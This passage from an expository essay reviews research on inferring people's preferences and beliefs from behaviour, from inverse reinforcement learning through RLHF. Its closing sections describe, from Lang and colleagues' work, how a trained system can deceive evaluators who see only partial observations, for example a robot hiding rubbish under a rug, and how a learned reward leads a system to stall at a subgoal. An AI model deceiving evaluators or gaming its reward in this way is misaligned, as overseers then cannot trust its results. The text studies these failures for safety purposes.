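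Skalse and Abate's observer knows the whole policy and infers every reward, including the cost of effort, so a wrong β changes only the units of those rewards. Halving β made the observer in the food-truck example much less confident because that observer saw only one walk and took the cost of walking as given.

Their later work also measures the size of the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all plans identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the transition probabilities or the discount rate, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

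The result about transition probabilities applies to false beliefs. The agent in these models uses the probabilities to predict the effects of its actions, so they represent its beliefs about the world. An observer who uses the true probabilities for someone with slightly different beliefs makes the kind of error the result describes.

The box example also shows how such a small error can matter so much. Someone who valued the prize at 104 and an empty box at −900 would still get 3.6 on average from a 90% chance. At 89%, the average would fall to −6.4, and she would leave the box alone. If an observer has to consider reward functions like this one, a one-point error in the probability can reverse the predicted choice. But if the observer knows that an empty box is worth nothing, mistaking 90% for 89% only changes the inferred value of the prize from 4 to 4.04.

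In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these results, but it is difficult to make sure that this doesn't exclude the true one. Their theorems concern the worst case, so they show that accuracy isn't guaranteed, not that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors but more accurate models reduced them.

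Another of Skalse and Abate's results concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose someone's utility for tea is 0.01 higher than for coffee. With β at 1, she chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If she preferred coffee by the same amount, she would choose tea 49.75% of the time. An observer who misjudged the frequency by half a percentage point could get her preference backwards, the largest possible error on their scale.

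They acknowledge that their proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent to everything, and that it would be natural to exclude such people. But requiring every reward function to have some minimum size would not exclude them, because a reward function can consist mostly of bonuses that cancel out. Its size then reveals little about how much the person cares.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

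Most of the difficulty described so far comes from uncertainty, because it allows beliefs to differ. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that uncertainty can also help with learning preferences.

One of their examples is a doctor in an emergency room who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A single number *c*, between 0 and 1, represents her priorities. Treating someone who isn't having a heart attack has a loss of *c*, and failing to treat someone who is has a loss of 1 − *c*. If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*) · *c* for treating and *q* · (1 − *c*) for not treating. She minimizes her expected loss by treating whenever *q* is at least *c*.

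If every test were conclusive, all doctors would treat the same patients, whatever their priorities. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of such decisions would reveal *c*. Inconclusive tests are more informative. If a doctor treats patients with a 25% chance of a heart attack but not those with a 15% chance, her *c* must be somewhere in between. To estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

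m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where *p* measures how common cases near her threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *p* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 738.

An observer can recover the doctor's priorities even if her decisions have a systematic flaw. Suppose she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. An observer who knows this can apply the same formula to the cases as she sees them. Without knowing which data she uses, the observer needs more decisions and some further assumptions. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, but it works only because the observer knows what kinds of flaw are possible.

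Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the observer and the doctor both know how likely a heart attack is, given the data. If the doctor's beliefs may be wrong, the same problem arises as with the box. Suppose she treats every patient whose true probability of a heart attack is at least 20%, and no others. She would do this if she judged the probabilities correctly and considered a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment. She would also do it if she considered the two mistakes equally bad but overestimated the odds of a heart attack by a factor of four, so that a 20% chance looked to her like 50%.

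This ambiguity matters when testing whether a doctor treats groups of patients fairly, one of the uses that Laidlaw and Russell propose. If she has a higher threshold for people without insurance, she may care less about missing their heart attacks, or she may underestimate their risk, which would call for a different remedy.

### Watching someone in many environments

An observer who can change the environment can learn more than one who only watches. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze who always takes the shortest path to a square marked *x*. Another square, *y*, is on some of the shortest paths. The agent may care only about *x*, or may also get a smaller reward from *y* and prefer paths that pass through it. The observer can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one of the new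 mazes, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away, so *y* must give the agent some reward.

Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because further experiments can remove it. They distinguish it from representational ambiguity, which comes from the choice of scale and origin for the rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no further experiment can distinguish them.

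If the observer can design any environment, a simple method removes all the experimental ambiguity, to any chosen precision. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states over several rounds, keeping the winners to find the best state and the losers to find the worst. In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives that state's position on the scale from worst to best. This is close to Ramsey's second step, except that the observer sets the odds directly.

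One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of about 0.01, 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to adjust the odds.

Observing behavior in several environments would also distinguish the two people who disagreed about the value of an empty box, since they act differently when the chance of finding the prize changes. It would not distinguish the perverse Harold from the ordinary one, because both behave the same way in every environment. Amin and Singh rule out the perverse Harold by assuming that the agent always acts optimally.

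That assumption also requires the agent to believe the stated odds. Suppose the hungry student values Mexican food at 10, Korean at 5 and Lebanese at 0. An observer offers him a choice between a Korean lunch and a gamble between the other two. He should be indifferent when the chance of Mexican food is 50%. But if he suspects the gamble is rigged and privately cuts any advertised chance of Mexican food by 40%, he will be indifferent when the advertised chance is 83%. The observer will then conclude that Korean food is worth 8.3 to him.

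## Learning preferences from people who hold false beliefs

An observer who knew that the student distrusted advertised odds could correct for this and conclude that Korean food is worth 5 to him. Several research groups have written programs that attempt this correction by inferring both what people get wrong and what they want. Behaviour alone cannot determine both, so each program relies on an assumption about the person.

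### A walk that ends at a donut shop

Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe. On the way, she stops at a donut shop, D2, and eats there, although another donut shop, D1, was closer to where she started. Her route makes no sense whichever food she wanted, since she should have kept walking to the cafe or gone to D1 for donuts.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, present a program that weighs possible explanations for a person's choices. If a woman eats at restaurant D2, for example, she may have meant to eat at the cafe and given in to temptation as she passed D2, she may not have known that restaurant D1 was open, or she may like D2 better than D1. They argue that an observer who treats every mistake as random noise will misjudge people whose mistakes are systematic. Their example is someone who smokes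 every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A program might predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, a theory of how people value future outcomes. It multiplies the value of an outcome *d* steps away by

1 / (1 + k · d)

where *k* sets how steeply the value falls. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, by 100 to 55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. When the 30th day comes, the person changes her mind and takes the $100. Someone who discounted by the same percentage for every day of delay would never change her mind in this way.

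A naive agent plans as though she will always weigh things as she does now, while a sophisticated agent foresees that she will change her mind and plans around it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 1, a donut is worth 10, a meal at the cafe is worth 20, and walking carries no penalty. D1 is 9 steps away, D2 is 10 steps away, and the cafe is 3 steps beyond D2. At the start, the cafe is worth 20/14 = 1.43 to Alice and D1 is worth 10/10 = 1, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of D2, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe only 20/4 = 5, so she goes in.

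Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end at D2, which is worth 10/11 = 0.91 to her at the start. A longer, 16-step route avoids D2 and leads to the cafe, which is worth 20/17 = 1.18, so she takes it. If someone closed the longer route, she would go straight to D1.

In the model, the expected utility of action *a* in state *s*, at a delay of *d* steps, is

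EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k · d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The naive agent predicts *a*′ using a delay of *d* + 1, as if she will see the next choice then as she does now. The sophisticated agent predicts *a*′ using a delay of 0, which will be the delay when she reaches *s*′.

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to everything about the agent that might explain the walk:

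P(b, U, Y, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | b, U, Y, k, β) · P(b, U, Y, k, β)

Here *b* is the agent's initial belief, U is her utility function, β is the softmax parameter, and Y indicates whether she is naive, is sophisticated or doesn't discount. Evans and colleagues start by treating all values within a set range as equally likely, then calculate the posterior on a grid.

These quantities depend on each other in the posterior. If the observer knows that Alice is naive, that *k* is 1 and that a donut is worth 10, then the cafe must be worth more than 14, or she would have gone to D1, and less than 40, or she would have walked past D2. Beliefs and desires also depend on each other, as they did for the student and the missing truck. Suppose Beth's longer route takes her past a noodle shop that is closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was almost sure the shop was open, but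 it gives no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

### Do people explain the walk in the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgments in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had also seen two earlier walks that suggested the agent preferred the cafe, and they knew she had accurate information. They then rated four explanations for the walk, and the highest ratings went to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. The alternatives included wanting variety and wanting a long walk.

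The second experiment allowed for the possibility that the agent was ignorant. Participants were told nothing about the agent's tastes or knowledge, and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The three most common kinds of explanation were the three the model scored highest. Participants gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than temptation, and the model scored them higher. Temptation explains the walk only if the cafe's value falls within a limited range, whereas a mistaken belief that the noodle shop is open explains it for any agent who likes noodles enough.

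In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same agent on three walks, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, because the agent's one trip there looked like Beth's careful avoidance of D2. Of the participants, 54% also said the agent preferred the cafe. An observer who assumed that people most often choose what they like best would say the agent prefers donuts.

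Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agrees with the model, but the majority is 27 people against 23. They give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, which already includes an even split. For 50 people, 7 points is only one standard error, so the interval should run from about 40% to 68%. The percentage is also hard to compare with the model's 0.59, because if everyone had shared the model's posterior and given the more probable answer, 100% would have chosen the cafe. The result does suggest that people don't just count visits, although guessing would also produce an even split.

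As with the hungry student, a closer match would not show that the model is right about what the agent wants. Evans and colleagues use human judgment as the standard because they think people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations. But the model assumes that Alice's real preferences are her undiscounted ones. Someone could object that she knew what she wanted when she walked into the donut shop, and that participants who blame temptation may just share the researchers' view of it. Human judgment is a particularly poor standard for a program meant to notice biases people miss. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative is a priority for future work.

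### Players who misjudge the controls

Alternatively, experimenters can know people's goals by assigning them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* with people who steer badly because they misjudge how the controls work. Unlike Alice, who might be wrong about which shops are open, these people are wrong about what their own actions do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a corridor has a flag at its right end. Button A moves a cart left and button B moves it right. A player whose goal is to reach the flag presses A. The observer initially gives a 10% chance that she has the buttons mixed up, and assumes that a player presses the button she thinks will move the cart toward the flag 95% of the time. The probability that she has them mixed up rises to 68% after one press of A and 98% after two.

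The next corridor has a flag at each end, and the observer doesn't know which one she wants. She presses A. An observer who assumed she understood the buttons would be 95% sure she wanted the left flag. An observer who had watched her in the first corridor would be 93% sure she wanted the right one, and could help by moving the cart right.

This works because the observer knew her goal in the first corridor. Otherwise, pressing A could equally have meant that she wanted to go left and understood the buttons, or that she wanted to go right and had them mixed up.

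Reddy and colleagues do the same thing for continuous control, where there are far more possible mistakes. Their method starts from the standard equation for the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state, γ is the discount rate, and the average is over possible next states. The person chooses actions by a softmax rule based on Q. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows how actions lead to next states and infers R. Reddy and colleagues assume that R is known for a set of training tasks. They infer how the person thinks actions lead to next states by searching for the mistaken model of the controls that makes her actions most probable.

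One training task would not be enough, because if a player has only aimed for one flag, the observer could explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every button leads straight to it. Having her aim for several targets rules this out, because a single set of beliefs about the buttons must explain all her attempts. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that she can only be wrong by mixing up which control has which real effect. This helps most when she makes the same mix-up everywhere.

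Once the program has learned the player's mistaken model, it no longer needs to be given her goal. When she presses a button, the program infers where she expects to go, then performs the action that comes closest to taking her there.

### Landing on the Moon

In their user study, Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The nine landing sites served as the different tasks.

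Players kept crashing as though they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, where forces are weaker. With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players took 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

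The program assisted each player using a model learned from earlier players' unassisted games. A model fitted afterwards to each player's own games was the same, so the program was correcting a mistake that the players shared.

Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that they identified the players' beliefs accurately. But a player who knows how strong gravity is might still react too slowly, and so play as if the game were slower. They acknowledge a related possibility, that people understand the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. They also compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so we can't tell whether simply slowing the spacecraft down would have helped as much.

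Simulated players allow a stricter test, because the researchers choose the false beliefs. In one simulation, the player believed that the arrow keys set a dot's velocity, when they changed its acceleration, so the dot overshot its target and swung back and forth around it. The program correctly inferred this false belief.

In another simulation, a player with scrambled controls moved around a grid of 49 squares. An observer failed to learn the rewards when it assumed that the player understood the controls, but succeeded when it first learned the player's false beliefs from training tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tested a method that infers beliefs and rewards at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect.

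Suitable training tasks may be hard to find outside games. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked how to get a person to pursue a specified reward in a real application. This is possible when someone can assign the goal, as when a driving instructor tells a learner where to park, but not when the reward depends on personal tastes, as in shopping.

### Fitting beliefs and costs together

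Animals can't follow instructions about what to value, so neuroscientists have to infer both what an animal assumes about a task and how much it wants to avoid each action. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) propose a method for this in *Inverse Rational Control*, first presented as *Inverse POMDP*. They assume that the animal is rational in the sense that it does what would be best if its own assumptions were true, even though those assumptions may be wrong.

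Pitkow described the method in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. The researchers give the animal's task to a family of artificial agents, each of which acts optimally for a different world, and look for the agent that behaves most like the animal.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box is an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can press a button to open the box in front of it, walk to the other box, or rest in between. Food gives a reward of 1 and resting gives 0.2, while pressing the button subtracts 0.3 and each of the two steps between the boxes subtracts 0.2.

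The simulated animal understands the task but is wrong about the rates:

| | Actual chance per time step | Chance the animal assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

These errors affect how soon the animal expects more food. Three steps after it empties box 1, the real chance that the box contains food again is 37%, but an animal that ignores the colour estimates it at 44%.

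The researchers gave the program 5,000 time steps of colours, movements and rewards, and had it estimate the animal's assumptions and costs. The program uses its current estimates to calculate what the animal probably believed at each moment, then adjusts the estimates to make the animal's actions more probable given those beliefs. It repeats these two steps in turn.

The program's estimates of the animal's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. Its estimates of the rates and costs were close but not exact, and the errors offset each other. The fitted animal was more optimistic about food than the real one, but it also had a higher cost for pressing the button. If food is worth 1, an animal that believes there is a 44% chance of food and has a pressing cost of 0.30 expects to gain 0.14 from a single press, as does one that believes there is a 54% chance and has a cost of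 0.40.

Wu and colleagues say that more data would reduce these errors. They also simulated a second animal with the estimated values, and it behaved much like the first. They present this as a success, which it is for predicting behaviour but not for telling beliefs and costs apart.

Brain activity might supply some of the missing evidence. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) combined the method with recordings of neural activity, again from an artificial subject. According to Pitkow, they trained a neural network to forage, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then found how its activity represented those beliefs.

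### What each method takes as given

The three methods need different information about the person or animal, and the researchers checked them in different ways.

| | Taken as given | Inferred | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The map, the form of discounting and a range for each unknown | Utilities, beliefs, discounting and reliability of choice | Other people's judgments |
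| Reddy and colleagues | The goals of the training tasks, how the controls really work, and that beliefs stay fixed | How the person thinks the controls work | Performance with assistance, and simulated players |
| Wu and colleagues | The structure of the task, the value of food, and what the animal sees | Assumed rates, costs of actions and changing beliefs | The known values of a simulated animal |

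Wu and colleagues infer beliefs and costs together and can check the answers, but only for a simulated animal built to fit their assumptions. Reddy and colleagues have the best evidence from real people, but they set the goals themselves, which avoids the hardest part of the problem. Evans and colleagues leave the most to be inferred, so their program often returns several explanations instead of one.

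Later researchers have tried to drop some of these assumptions, including the one that a person's false beliefs never change. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) infer how doctors' beliefs about liver transplants change over the years. In their model, doctors are unsure how much each feature of a patient or an organ matters, and learn from results that the observer never sees. The method could show, for instance, whether a new guideline has changed the weight doctors give to a particular feature. Hüyük and colleagues point out that such beliefs are harder to infer than beliefs about the current situation. An observer can often see everything that the hungry student saw, but not how satisfied a doctor was with an operation.

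People may also be ignorant because finding out wasn't worth the trouble, which economists call rational inattention. Suppose a shopper is about to buy a kettle, and there is a 10% chance that another shop sells it for £15 less. Going there to look would cost her the equivalent of £2, but her expected saving is only £1.50, so she doesn't look. If the other shop does turn out to be cheaper, an observer who assumes that she knew will conclude that she was willing to pay at least £13 extra to use the first shop.

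To avoid this mistake, the observer has to infer how much effort it takes the person to pay attention, as well as the person's utilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes methods for estimating both, and applies them to problems such as deciding when to stop gathering evidence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects this research to economists' models of choice over time and to Bayesian theory of mind.

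Researchers have also begun to apply inverse rational control to people. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) had adapted it to tasks with continuous movement. In the preprint *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2026) used it to compare autistic and non-autistic people who steered through virtual reality to the place where a target had briefly appeared. The groups performed similarly overall, but the autistic participants made more frequent and more abrupt movements. Using the model, the researchers attributed these movements to a lower subjective cost of acting. They also found that the autistic participants weighted sensory evidence differently.

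Earlier models assumed that both groups had the same preferences, so every difference between them would have had to come from perception or belief. Allowing preferences to vary is more realistic, but it also introduces the trade-off that Wu and colleagues found. Someone might correct her course often because corrections feel like little effort, or because she doubts that she is on course.

### Inferring a shopper's mind from her browsing

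A web shop can record plenty of customer behaviour but can't control what its customers want. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the mental states of 46 Amazon shoppers from their clicks, searches and scrolling. The researchers, most of whom work at the bank JPMorganChase, also built a demonstration banking app that arranges itself to suit the user's inferred personality.

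Their system uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, at most stages. It first describes each action in words and reconstructs the alternatives on the page. It then proposes several beliefs that might explain the choice, and keeps up to 50 varied ones for each shopper. It uses these to write seven different personality profiles that could each explain the shopper's behaviour. It then combines the profiles' predictions, and shifts the result towards the population average when the evidence is weak. Processing one shopper costs about $79.

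Reconstructing the alternatives plays the same role as working out what the hungry student could see. But the system doesn't explicitly calculate how probable an action would be under each belief. Most of what Chen and colleagues call beliefs are also closer to desires or character traits. For example, when a shopper picks a decorative air freshener from eight versions, the system proposes that she values subtle luxury. It doesn't account for the possibility that she wrongly thought the plainer ones were out of stock.

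Unlike Alice, these shoppers had answered questions about themselves. The system predicted their answers to 12 questions about shopping with an average error of 0.94 on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues report this as 76.6% accuracy, but always giving the middle answer would score at least 50% on their measure. Two simpler ways of using the language model scored 71.9% and 72.5%.

The system was less successful with personality. Its average error on five standard traits was 0.762, compared with 0.836 for assuming that everyone matches published averages. Predicting the average of these 46 shoppers for everyone would have lowered the error to 0.662, though a real shop wouldn't know that average. The predictions' average correlation with the shoppers' own scores was only 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the system did little to tell one person from another. The simpler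 methods did even worse, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a language model asked for a single interpretation falls back on stereotypes, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert.

Claude Opus 4.6 predicted shoppers' exact next action 25.7% of the time with the inferred profiles, 17.1% with profiles based on interviews and surveys, and 19.1% with no profiles. Chen and colleagues caution that part of this advantage may come from the format, because the inferred profiles describe specific shopping episodes and the others describe general traits. They mention holding back some sessions only for a separate test of which products people would look for, so the inferred profiles may also contain information about the actions they helped to predict.

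None of these tests measured what the shoppers believed about the products. Suppose a woman buys a lamp for £30 without scrolling down to an identical one for £20. The system reads the page's code, which lists both lamps, so it could infer that she doesn't care about price. Chen and colleagues would have needed to ask her or track her eye movements to find out whether she had noticed the cheaper lamp.

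## Learning preferences from people's comparisons of AI behaviour

Chen and colleagues had to guess what shoppers wanted from what they clicked on. A developer can instead show people two examples of behaviour and ask which they prefer. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used to train ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other language models. Evaluators compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to a question or two short clips of a robot. A program then fits a reward model, which tends to give higher scores to the outputs people preferred. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Because human comparisons are expensive, some developers also use language models as judges, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

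The program usually assumes that evaluators follow the softmax rule. When β is 1, an evaluator picks the higher-scoring of two outputs 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 99% of the time if they differ by 5.

Here the program is the observer, and it has to infer the evaluator's mind. Her choices, like the hungry student's, depend on her beliefs as well as her desires. She may be wrong about what happened out of view. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved of the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. An evaluator may also be wrong about what will happen next. Someone comparing two unfinished chess games may prefer the one where her side has captured the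 queen only because she expects the capture to lead to a win.

### Three models of a comparison

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, examine mistakes about what comes next. A partial trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as a clip that stops before the robot reaches its goal. They compare three ways in which an evaluator might score one:

- Partial return is the total reward within the clip, Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ).
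- Cumulative advantage measures how good each action was compared with the best one available, Σₜ [Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)]. V\*(s) is the total reward that the best plan would earn from state *s*, and Q\*(s, a) is the total for taking action *a* first and following the best plan afterwards. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative ones.
- Bootstrapped return adds what the evaluator expects after the clip, Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T). Here s_T is the state in which the clip ends, and V is her own estimate, which may be wrong.

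Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot at a junction is looking for a treasure worth 10 points and loses 1 point for each step. A corridor on the right leads to the treasure in seven steps. A door on the left leads to an empty room, where the trip ends. The evaluator wrongly thinks the treasure is one step beyond that room.

She compares two one-step clips. In one the robot goes through the door, and in the other it enters the corridor. She expects a further return of 10 − 1 = 9 after the door and 10 − 6 = 4 after the first step of the corridor. The bootstrapped returns are therefore −1 + 9 = 8 for the door and −1 + 4 = 3 for the corridor. The difference is 5, so she picks the door 99% of the time.

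Now suppose that the observer knows the real layout, the value of the treasure, and the value of every step except the one through the door. If it assumes partial return, the door step must be worth 5 more than the corridor step, so the door step is worth 4. If it assumes cumulative advantage, it also assumes that the evaluator knows the layout. The corridor is really worth 10 − 7 = 3 in total, so the door must be worth 8 in total. Nothing comes after the door, so the step itself must be worth 8.

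If the observer assumes bootstrapped return, this comparison doesn't show how much of the 5 comes from the step and how much from what the evaluator expects afterwards. Suppose the robot can also reach the empty room by a side passage that takes two ordinary steps. Clips of the passage and the door end in the same place, so her expectations about that place cancel out. She picks the door over the passage 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1. The passage has a total reward of −2, so the door step must have a reward of −1. Her strong preference for the door over the corridor must therefore come from what she expects to happen next.

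| Model the observer assumes | Inferred reward for the door step | Total by the door | Total by the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cumulative advantage | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Only the robot trained on the last of these rewards would go down the corridor and find the treasure. Showing the other two observers the side passage would not fully solve their problem, because neither model can fit both comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward inferred under partial return then depends on which pairs the evaluator sees most often, even if all her expectations are correct.

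### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove that an observer can separate goals from beliefs in this way whenever the evaluator's preferences satisfy two axioms.

The reward axiom requires that her preferences among complete futures match a ranking by expected long-run reward, for some reward function. These futures go on forever and may involve chance.

The alignment axiom connects those preferences to her preferences among clips. She must have beliefs about how the world works and how the robot will behave, and she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future those beliefs lead her to expect after it. The beliefs can be wrong, but they must be the same for every clip. They must also imply that a clip's effect is temporary, so that how often the robot visits each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it starts.

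If both axioms hold, some pair of functions *r* and V reproduces all her preferences among clips, and in every such pair *r* ranks complete futures as she does. The observer can therefore fit both functions to her comparisons, discard V along with any false expectations in it, and keep *r*. The observer can separate the two because *r* counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end.

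The theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal desires, because the alignment axiom is an assumption about how desires lead to choices. The axiom rules out an evaluator who always picks the clip she likes less. The theorem also assumes that she can see everything in the clip that affects the reward, and that watching clips doesn't change her beliefs about the world. The observer needs to know her preferences among all possible clips, including clips of different lengths and with different starting points. If her choices are noisy, the observer needs enough of them to work out which clip she prefers.

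Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated evaluators who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered nearly the same reward function from each, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. It learned more slowly when expectations influenced the choices more, and faster when both clips ended in the same place.

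These evaluators chose exactly as the program assumed. The method also works if evaluators choose by partial return, since V is then 0 everywhere. But if they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers what they want.

### Mistaking means for ends

Developers commonly fit reward models using partial return, an approach that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out what happens if evaluators instead choose by bootstrapped return. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with enough data the fitted reward is the evaluator's V plus a constant. The reward model therefore scores a state by how good a position she thinks it is to be in, even though she may not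 want that state for its own sake.

One example is a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes their taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes their taste and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

Even a slight confusion of this kind can do harm when the evaluator isn't wrong about anything. In the main example, a system waits in a resting state that it can leave only occasionally. It then passes through a preparatory state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to rest. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the resting state has a 1% chance of success. A system that always tries to move on earns an average of about 0.97 per step.

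Now suppose the reward model gives the preparatory state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Under this model, moving on earns 1.03 per step, while staying in the preparatory state forever earns 5. A system trained on this reward will stay there and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained a system to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

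### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A language model may search the web or run software before it answers, while the evaluator sees only the answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case. The system goes through a sequence of states *s*, and the evaluator sees only some observations *o*. From these she forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence occurred. She then scores what she saw by averaging over the possibilities:

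score(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

G(s) is the return, which is the total reward of the whole sequence. Her choices follow the softmax rule applied to these scores.

Ordinary RLHF treats the human evaluator's score as the true return, so it trains the system to do whatever looks best to her. Lang and colleagues prove that when this is not what is actually best, the trained system differs from an ideal one in at least one of two ways. It leads her to overrate its results more, or it gives up true return to make her underrate them less. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to her.

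An observer that knew her beliefs could try to correct for them, but her scores may still fit more than one set of values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot tidies a room and the evaluator sees only a photo. When the room looks tidy, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the rubbish is in the bin and a 20% chance that it is under the rug. She values using the bin at 10 and using the rug at 0, the same as leaving the room untidy, so she scores the photo 8. The observer can infer only that 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 8, where *x* is the value of using the bin and *y* is the value of using the rug. Values of 10 and 0 fit this equation, but so do 5 and 20, and a robot trained on the second pair would sweep the rubbish under the rug.

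A photo from another angle could settle the matter. If she then thinks the bin and the rug are equally likely, she gives a score of 5, and only 10 and 0 fit both scores. She doesn't need to look under the rug. Her percentages don't need to be accurate, as long as the observer knows them.

The general rule is that her choices determine the return function, up to an added constant, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

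Here B is the table of her beliefs, and Γ is the table that converts rewards for individual states into returns for whole sequences. The kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that would leave all her scores the same. The image, im Γ, contains every change to the returns that some reward function could produce. No number of comparisons can detect a nonzero change that is in both sets, and Lang and colleagues call these changes the ambiguity. These changes can alter which behaviour is best, unlike the potential shaping in Skalse and Abate's analysis.

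When there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. If the second photo left the evaluator 50% sure of the bin but the observer assumes 49%, it infers values of about 9.9 and 0.3. But the guarantee is weaker when her beliefs hardly vary. If the second photo had left her 79% sure and the observer assumed 78%, it would infer 9 and 4.

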